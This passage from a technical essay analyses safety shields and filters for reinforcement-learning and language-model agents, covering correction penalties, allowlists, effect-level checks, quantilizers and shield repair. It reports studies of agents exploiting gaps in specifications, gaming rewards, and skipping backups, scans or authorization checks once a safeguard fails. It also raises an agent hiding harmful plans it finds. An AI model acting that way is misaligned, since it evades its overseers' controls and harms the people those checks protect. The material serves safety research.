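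Training improved a lot. The filtered agents broke the limits in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% to 83% for the unfiltered ones. The fastest of them also reached 80% of its final return seven times sooner than the fastest unfiltered agent. (The filtered agents also started each episode from a state that the filter could keep safe, which accounts for part of this.)

None of this helps with harmful actions that the filter permits. When the filter permits an action, the proposed and executed actions are identical, so the penalty is zero whether or not the action is harmful. The penalty therefore doesn't change the ranking of policies that never trigger the filter. It also doesn't change the best achievable reward, because the agent can always propose the action the filter would have executed instead. So if a harmful permitted plan scores highest without the penalty, it still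 scores highest with it.

The penalty also applies to harmless actions that the filter blocks by mistake, and its size doesn't necessarily reflect how dangerous an action is. In the Snake experiment, the agent lost 100 points under the strict informed shield for a corridor with a 2% chance of a collision. The game deducts 100 points for losing, so that risk is equivalent to a penalty of about 2 points.

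Adding more signals from the same filter has the same limitation. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) uses penalties for the size of the correction, how far the proposed action would have broken the filter's constraints, and cases where the filter had to relax a constraint because it could not satisfy all of them. All three penalties come from the filter's own constraints, so a harmful action that satisfies those constraints receives no penalty.

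A penalty for actually breaking a rule covers more, and a penalty for the harm itself covers more still:

| What the designers penalize | Shield permits a violation because its model is wrong | Specification omits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections by the shield | No penalty | No penalty |
| Violations that occur | Penalty | No penalty |
| Harm that occurs | Penalty | Penalty, if someone detects the harm |

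For example, the delivery robot that falls from a wrongly permitted ledge could learn from a penalty for falls but not from a correction penalty. However, the agent has to cause the harm, at least in simulation, before it can learn from the penalty. Someone also has to measure the harm, and any flaw in the measurement becomes a new gap.

### Removing the shield after training

Under some conditions, penalizing blocked actions produces an agent that stays safe without its shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), a backup policy takes over whenever the agent proposes an action that is riskier than the backup's own choice by more than an allowed margin. The learning algorithm treats the takeover as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1, so the agent also loses any reward it could have earned afterwards.

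In the simplest version of their theorem, the trained agent's chance of failure without the shield is at most the backup policy's chance plus $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the agent falls short of the best possible total reward in the modified problem. This bound is useful only if the agent is very close to optimal. With rewards of up to 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the total can reach 100. An agent that falls 1% short of that total has $\varepsilon = 1$, so the bound is at least 1 and tells us nothing about the chance of failure. A larger penalty tightens the bound, because the added term is $\varepsilon$ divided by the size of the penalty.

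The shield must also leave the agent at least one permitted action in every state. Otherwise the agent may find it worthwhile to collect reward on the way to a state where it can't avoid the penalty. In one experiment, a simulated running robot had to keep part of its body within a set range of heights. A simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action prevented every violation in training, but the robot was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left some states with no permitted action. The robot was consistently safe after training with rules that looked several steps ahead.

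Some more recent work removes the filter after training. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) combine a filter with a safety reward during training, then deploy the policy without the filter. They report that a humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under this policy, which they describe as having internalized the constraints. *HULK* (2026) follows their method for a humanoid robot that walks while exerting force. It also removes the filter, but states that the unfiltered policy does not inherit the theoretical guarantee.

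Another approach trains the policy to copy the filter. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) uses the safe actions that were carried out as training targets and gives more weight to cases where the filter intervened. The policy learns the filter's decisions directly, including any mistaken decisions to allow an action.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in place after training, because its policies learn strategies that work well with that filter's corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not reduce long-run performance. If the filter prevents all violations, restricts the agent no more than necessary and stays on, an agent that trains with it converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraints. The agent doesn't have to learn anything about safety, so all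 the protection comes from the filter.

### Learning what a prohibition is for

Armstrong proposes that an agent treat several patches as examples and infer the general rule behind them, as the cleaning robot should do with its rules about vases. Even a single patch requires some such generalization, he notes, since a rule against breaking white vases has to apply in every room and in any light. He hopes that an agent given enough varied patches could infer quite different prohibitions, such as one against imprisoning small children, but he leaves open whether it could do so without simply learning to manipulate the people who write the patches.

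Learning algorithms often favor simple rules that fit the data. This helps with the vases, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a long list of colors, but it is a problem when the wrong rule is simpler. The wrong rule can also fit the data better. Suppose people write a patch whenever they notice the agent doing something harmful. "Avoid harm" and "avoid harm that people notice" are both consistent with every patch, but only the second explains why some harmful actions were never patched.

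Training behind a shield creates the same problem. If the shield misclassifies 10 of 1,000 actions, the rule "avoid what is harmful" conflicts with the training signal on those 10, while "avoid what the shield blocks" fits all 1,000. To teach the intended rule, designers need examples where the two rules differ, labeled by actual harm. Those examples are the shield's errors, most of which the designers don't know about.

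Language models have an advantage here because they were trained on a great deal of text about why people make rules. The evidence on whether they act on this knowledge is indirect and mixed. The loophole experiments by Liu and colleagues, which used a growing list of patches, were close to Armstrong's setup, and the model often seemed to ignore what the patches were for. But the training rewarded every new exploit, so a model that respected the patches' purpose would have received less reward. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of the incentive than about what the model could infer.

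SpecBench suggests the opposite, since the stronger models seemed to better understand the purpose of its visible tests. But those tests described what the software should do, and a model may infer the purpose of a task more easily than the purpose of a restriction on how to do it.

An experiment that forbids one exploit and measures only that exploit can't show whether the model has inferred the purpose of the rule or moved to another exploit. A better test would plant two exploits that are wrong for the same reason, forbid one, and measure how often the model uses the other. Compared with a baseline where neither is forbidden, that rate should fall if the model infers the purpose of the rule and rise if it moves to the nearest unblocked strategy.

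### Agents that do not look for gaps

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to designing agents whose only aim is to find the plan that an evaluator rates highest. The evaluator could be a person, a separate program or a part of the agent. Such an agent is looking for plans that fool the evaluator, and Turner doubts that anyone can build an evaluator that withstands this. But he thinks designers can avoid the problem by not building agents this way.

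He illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her child to work hard. One version of the child wants to do whatever she would judge to be hard work, while the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike, but as the first child gets smarter, he discovers flaws in his mother's judgment. For example, she may unconsciously favor plans that involve spending time near a gym teacher she has a crush on. The second child has no reason to look for such flaws, because exploiting them would not help him work hard.

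Turner argues that the problem appears even for simple goals such as planting flowers, if a superintelligent agent searches a large enough space of real-world plans for the highest-rated one. He concludes that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the complexity of human values. He accepts that anyone who picks the best-looking option tends to pick one they have overrated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. But it grows with the number of options, and it is usually small for a person choosing among three research projects.

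This denies the first of Yudkowsky's preconditions, that the agent searches widely for whatever scores highest. It doesn't depend on the rules being complete. In the gap model, it means that $n$ stays small, or that the agent draws its plans from a distribution in which harmful ones are rare. If an agent considers only a few sensible plans, its chance of choosing one in the gap would be about the share of sensible plans that lie there, however many exploits exist.

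The objection is strong against an agent that studies its shield for weaknesses, but an agent can also enter the gap without looking for it. The delivery robot takes the ledge because that route is fast. When Yudkowsky's happiness system plans to give people heroin, it isn't fooling its own evaluation, because it does aim for the brain states that heroin produces. Turner's second child is safe because he values what his mother values. An agent that values something slightly different could sincerely pursue it and still do harm that the rules permit.

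Turner explicitly exempts using an evaluator to train an agent, as long as the agent doesn't come to aim at the evaluator's rating. But training is itself a search, so an agent that stumbles on a rewarding harmful action its shield doesn't block could learn to repeat it without ever looking for a loophole.

Researchers could test the disagreement by letting one trained agent choose among 1, 10 or 1,000 of its own plans and measuring how often the chosen plan is harmful but permitted. If Yudkowsky's argument applies to that agent, the rate should rise with the number of plans. On Turner's view, it should change little if the agent values what the rule protects. The closest existing result is from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who found that gaming increased when models reasoned longer, though the increase was clear for only half of the models.

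Researchers could also tell the agent about a harmful permitted plan that scores better than any honest one. The agent then doesn't have to search for the plan, so the experiment tests only whether it uses it. If it declines, and keeps declining when the honest route gets harder, that would support Turner. If it uses the plan, then it had failed to find such plans by itself only because its ability was limited, and a more capable version might find them.

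## Ways to rely less on a complete list of prohibitions

Training an agent's aims may make it less inclined to use harmful plans that its safety specification misses. Designers can also change the system around the agent so that gaps in the specification do less damage. They can forbid everything they haven't approved, write rules about effects instead of methods, limit how hard the agent searches for plans, or revise the rules over time.

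### Permitting known-good plans

Yudkowsky recommends permitting known-good plans instead of forbidding known-bad ones. A shield built this way will, by default, block any plan that nobody thought of. The designers no longer have to describe every harmful neighbor of a forbidden plan, so the argument's second precondition no longer holds. If their list of permitted plans is incomplete, the agent loses a useful option, and people will probably notice that sooner than they would notice a loophole.

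An agent that could only repeat approved plans would be of little use, so a useful agent has to generalize from them. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the difficulty with a guessing game. Someone has a set of numbers in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers but includes infinitely many numbers that nobody asked about. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" includes nine numbers, "primes from 3 to 19" includes seven, and a list of the four confirmed numbers includes only those. A conservative category is a fairly simple rule that fits the answers and includes as little as possible, even if a simpler rule also fits.

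Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other objects. None of the objects was a poisoned burrito, so the simplest rule that fits them doesn't exclude poison. If people add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, the rule may still allow ricin. A conservative rule would probably exclude both without the designers having to think of poisons, because the five good burritos contained neither.

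In the warehouse robot example, suppose human drivers moved light loads at up to 2 m/s and 50 kg loads at up to 1 m/s. The simplest limits that cover their records are "at most 50 kg and at most 2 m/s", but these also permit moving 50 kg at 2 m/s, which is dangerous. A rule that stays close to the recorded combinations excludes this, even though nobody mentioned momentum.

An agent can also plan conservatively. If asked to make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy the ingredients and cook them instead of designing a machine that assembles burritos molecule by molecule. If an unusual step looks much better than the ordinary ones, the agent can ask a person about it.

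Conservative agents miss useful new strategies. A conservative version of Eurisko, for example, would probably have designed an ordinary fleet. Flagging novel plans for review recovers some of these strategies, but reviewers then have to judge plans that are unfamiliar to them.

A conservative planner can still choose harmful plans within the approved categories. Yudkowsky notes that such a planner, asked to produce smiles, might administer existing drugs like heroin instead of inventing new ones. In the happiness example, conservatism would rule out the new drug and the altered brains but not the original harmful plan. He also warns that a powerful optimizer might find a dangerous case within whatever counts as conservative, though he thinks the idea might be simple enough to have no loopholes.

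In the gap model, suppose the approved categories admit 1% of the safe plans and 0.1% of the gap plans. The gap share then falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, and with $a = 2$ the gap overtakes at 100 million plans instead of a million. This filter protects well against an agent of limited ability, but a strong enough search still reaches the gap.

### Attaching rules to effects

A rule can name a method ("scan the file with this tool, then upload it with that one") or an effect ("no file leaves the system unless someone has scanned its current contents"). An agent can evade the first rule by using another tool. The second covers every tool that could send the file, including ones the designers don't know about, so they don't have to list them all.

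Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested what language model agents do when a safeguard stops working. They gave seven models twelve tasks that involved editing files, uploading files or querying databases. Each task required a protective step, such as making a backup, scanning for sensitive content or checking access rights. In some runs the researchers made the protective step fail temporarily, in others they caused random faults, and in the rest they changed nothing.

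A run counted as a security downgrade if the agent met a fault and then carried out the sensitive operation without the required protection. This happened in 41 of 249 runs where the protective step failed, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random faults. Part of the difference arose because the agents encountered the two kinds of fault at different rates. The agent still completed its task in 39 of the 50 downgraded runs, so a test that checked only the result would have missed most of them.

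A failed safeguard is similar to a blocked action but not an example of one, because the fault ruled out the safe plan instead of a harmful one. In both cases, agents switch to another plan. Here, they finished the upload the task asked for but skipped the scan. However, nothing suggests that they were searching hard for the highest score.

Agents also skipped protection in 84 of 251 runs without a fault. In runs with a failing safeguard, GPT-4.1 mini worked unprotected from the start in 25 of 36, while DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36. Carelessness therefore accounts for much of the unsafe behavior, and it varies widely between models.

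Telling the agents about the failure didn't reliably help. In a further experiment with four models, agents continued toward unprotected operations in 68 runs after a verification tool correctly reported that the protection was missing.

Ma and colleagues then built ARGUS, a shield that checks conditions at the moment an operation takes effect. Before a file edit, it checks whether an identical copy of the original exists, made by any tool. Before an upload, it checks that a valid scan and authorization cover the file's current contents and its destination, so changing the file after the scan invalidates the scan. The agent can test a new plan on copies of the data first, but ARGUS checks every operation again when the agent carries it out.

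A separate experiment tested four models over 864 runs with no enforcement, enforcement that only blocked, or enforcement that also suggested compliant ways to continue. All 97 losses of protection occurred in the 288 runs without enforcement. A correctly built gate should prevent every loss, as the researchers acknowledge, so the result mainly confirms that the gate worked on these tasks.

When the protective service failed, the agents completed more tasks if blocking came with suggestions than under blocking alone. GPT-4o mini went from 9 of 35 tasks to 21 of 33, and DeepSeek Flash from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The suggestions didn't add any tools, since the compliant route was available in every condition. This fits the gap inequality, in which having a good permitted plan protects people as much as closing a loophole does.

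Effect-level rules need a check at every place where the effect can occur. Ma and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't extend to tools that bypass the gate. Each domain also needs its own component, although adding payments required no change to the shared part of ARGUS.

Rules about effects still miss any effect that nobody listed. A rule against uploading confidential files doesn't stop an agent from describing one in an email unless the designers count that as an upload. A program also has to be able to check whether the effect has occurred, which it can do for "an identical copy exists" but not for "the customer has understood the terms."

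### Limiting the search

In the gap model, rare harmful plans get chosen only when the agent examines many plans, which suggests a different approach. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which need not take the highest-scoring plan it can find. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the designers choose a trusted distribution $\gamma$ over actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $k$ of that distribution.

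Actions in the top fraction become $1/k$ times as likely as they were, and all the others drop to zero. No action therefore becomes more than $1/k$ times as likely as under $\gamma$. For any harm $c(x) \ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of a trusted distribution of actions causes at most 100 times as much expected harm as sampling from the whole distribution. Unlike a list of prohibitions, this bound covers harms that nobody has described.

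In the gap model with $a = 2$ and a gap share of 1 in 1,000, the results are as follows.

| Fraction $k$ | Score a plan needs | Bound on the chance of ending in the gap | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 100% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 9.3 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.0001% | 14.8 | 100% | 62% |

An unlimited maximizer in the same model almost always ends in the gap. At $k = 1\%$ the bound is about ten times the actual chance, because it allows for the worst case, in which every gap plan ranks above nearly all the safe ones. Taking the best of 100 random plans similarly makes any plan at most 100 times as likely, and the chance of ending in the gap is about 0.9%.

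A 1% quantilizer performs worse than the best safe plan among a million, averaging less than 6 compared with about 14. Its designers also have to know that harm is rare under the trusted distribution. If 1 in 1,000 of a human trader's actions were illegal market manipulation, and these were the most profitable ones, a quantilizer with $k = 0.1\%$ would take only those actions.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. Call the omitted value $I$, and suppose that it averages at least $-L$ over the human demonstrations and never exceeds $c$. The quantilizer's expected true performance is then at least

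$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{L}{k} - \frac{1-k}{k}\,c,$$

where $U$ is the explicit score. Suppose $k = 10\%$, $L = 1$ and $c = 5$. If 90% of the demonstrations have an omitted value of 5 and the other 10% have −55, the average is −1, as the assumption allows. But the worst 10% may be exactly the ones with the highest explicit scores, and the quantilizer would then lose 55 every time. If the omitted value is never positive, so that $c = 0$, the loss can't exceed 10. If it has no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee at all, and only plain imitation does.

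Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent that maximized the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizing agent on the true objective in all three tasks. The quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

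MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they face repeated decisions. If an agent samples from the top 10% of actions under a trusted distribution at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence can become up to 10 billion times as likely as under that distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

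Developers of language models more often use a softer limit, a penalty on the average divergence from a base model (the KL divergence in Marklund and colleagues' formula). A small average divergence can still allow rare, extreme outputs. Suppose an output has a chance of 1 in 10 billion under the base model and a proxy reward of a million. A policy that produces it 1% of the time gains 10,000 in average reward, and its divergence is only about 0.17. A 1% quantilizer would produce that output at most once in 100 million attempts on average.

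Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in the reward have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty for diverging from the base model, while being no more useful than that model. With light tails, the penalty works. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they expect that future sources of reward may not be.

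*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead penalizes an agent for reaching situations that a trusted base policy would rarely reach. The car that stops on the ramp in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation is an example, since human drivers almost never do this. The paper proves that

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

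where each $\Delta$ is an improvement over the base policy, each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's states and actions depart from the base policy's. With $r = 0.8$ and a proxy improvement of one standard deviation, a $\chi^2$ of 1 guarantees a true improvement of half a standard deviation. With a $\chi^2$ of 4 the guarantee is gone.

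Random noise can also limit the search. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyzes a system that generates $n$ answers and picks one by a noisy score. With normally distributed errors, the amount by which the score overrates the chosen answer grows without limit as $n$ increases if there is no noise, but levels off if there is. If the noise setting equals the standard deviation of the errors, the overrating stops at one standard deviation, but the chosen answer outscores a random one at most about 76% of the time.

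All of these methods need a trustworthy base, and developers usually have only a learned imitation of one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that staying close to such an imitation gives weak protection, because an imitator that is unsure what a person would do assigns some probability to actions the person would never take. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator that follows the principle "Don't do anything I might never do". This imitator may have no action it can safely take and need to ask for help, possibly for as long as it operates.

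### Revising the shield

A shield can also change when its assumptions fail. Interval shields allow for uncertain probabilities in advance, but they still rely on a fixed list of possible events. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) revise that list in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. GR(1) is a form of temporal logic whose restrictions let a computer build a shield reasonably quickly. A GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must provide as long as those assumptions hold.

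One example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules, and the original shield's behavior is undefined.

The repair works in four steps.

1. A monitor detects that an observation contradicts an assumption, and the system pauses the agent's normal operation.
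2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. Here it drops the claim that high water and methane never coincide.
3. A second program checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees. If it can't, this program produces an example of how the environment could force a failure, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees. The pumping rule becomes "run when the water is high and there is no methane".
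4. The second program builds a new shield from the revised specification.

The researchers trained agents in a mine where the assumption held and then evaluated them in one where it sometimes failed. They measured compliance against the repaired rules.

| Controller | Complied after the change | Average reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | Never | −672 |
| Learning agent, fixed shield | Never | −747 |
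| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | Always | −1,018 |
| Learning agent, shield with repair | Always | −765 |

The static shield in this comparison enforced both rules whenever it could and otherwise let the agent's action through. With the repaired shield, the agent complied throughout and lost little reward.

In the other experiment, based on the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but after the change the submarine used two per step once its supply had fallen to 48. The fixed shield failed almost every time. The repaired shield always kept the submarine supplied but gave up the goal of rescuing divers at some depths.

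Repair lets the rules change when conditions change. Georgescu and colleagues prove that each repair leaves the assumptions and the guarantees either unchanged or weaker. Weaker assumptions make a shield more cautious, and weaker guarantees make it more permissive. The method therefore corrects errors in the environment model but never adds a missing prohibition. Someone also has to decide which guarantee to weaken. The researchers assumed that running the pump when methane was present was the greater danger, and a different ranking would have produced a logically sound shield that risks an explosion. An agent that scores better under weaker rules might also gain from provoking a violation, which the experiments did not test.

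The main drawback is the computation and time the method takes, since the repair loop can be slow for large specifications. The method also requires a description of the world in discrete states.

Repair after a violation comes too late when the violation is itself the harm or makes the harm unavoidable. In Seaquest, the greatest depth is 92 and the submarine rises 4 per step, so surfacing from the bottom takes 23 steps, or 46 units of oxygen at the faster rate. The faster rate began with 48 units left, which was just enough. If it had begun with 30 units left, the old shield could have left the submarine at the bottom, where even a perfect repair would not have saved it.

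The water tank is worse off because its shield uses coarse labels, which reveal a pressure surge only when the tank overflows. With exact readings, the monitor could detect after one second that the level had risen from 93 to 96. A repair could then drop the three-second rule, which only limits wear, and close the valve at once. So repair can prevent irreversible harm only if a warning sign appears early enough to leave time to detect the problem, rebuild the shield and escape.

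When a more capable agent finds a harmful plan that the specification permits, the monitor may give no warning, because the environment still behaves as the model predicts and no assumption fails. Designers therefore need to re-check the shield whenever the agent changes, as well as when the environment does.

Suppose an agent's search in the gap model grows from 10,000 plans to a million. Designers who re-check after each tenfold increase can act when the chance of ending in the gap is 24%, while those who wait for the full hundredfold increase can't act until it is 55%. Nobody knows how to convert a new model release into a number of plans, and Pan and colleagues found that behavior can shift abruptly between one network size and the next. So checking before every release and during long training runs is safer than scheduling checks based on an estimated trend.

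The re-check needs a search at least as strong as the new agent's, and the simplest way to get one is to have the new agent look for harmful plans that the shield permits. The agent could conceal what it finds, so designers would also want to use a different searcher. New tools require a re-check even if the agent is otherwise the same, because they add channels that the shield may not cover.

Ma and colleagues give a small-scale example of why an old approval can't be trusted indefinitely. In 112 scripted cases, an authorization expired, changed or became unavailable between the approval of a plan and its final operation. A version of ARGUS that relied on the earlier authorization stopped none of these operations, while a version that rechecked it at the last moment stopped all of them. Similarly, a shield's test result applies to the agent used in the test.

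### When a fixed shield is enough

A fixed shield also has advantages. Designers need to prove its properties only once, inspectors can examine a specification that won't change afterward, and nobody can loosen the rules by provoking a repair or pressing for an exception. These advantages are worth having wherever three conditions hold.

**The domain is enumerable.** The designers can list every state and transition that matters for safety. The full domain can be large, because a shield can leave out anything irrelevant to the harm, as the water tank's shield leaves out the heater.

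**The action interface is complete**, meaning that every action that could cause the harm passes through the shield. This is easiest to arrange for a machine with a few valves or motors, and hardest for an agent that talks to people, because it could persuade them to take actions for it that the shield doesn't check.

**People can describe the harm exactly.** For example, a sensor can check whether "the level exceeds 100 liters", but not whether "the customer feels misled".

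When all three conditions hold, a more capable agent can only become better at choosing among safe routes. If the specification tolerates some risk, the shield must also limit the total risk of a run.

Designers can often create these conditions by narrowing the task. Suppose an agent pays invoices through a gateway that never releases more than $500 a day. If the gateway is the only way to move money, the company's direct loss can't exceed $500 a day, whatever strategy the agent finds. The limit doesn't stop the agent from sending a supplier a threatening message. Preventing that harm requires another safeguard, or an agent that can't send messages.
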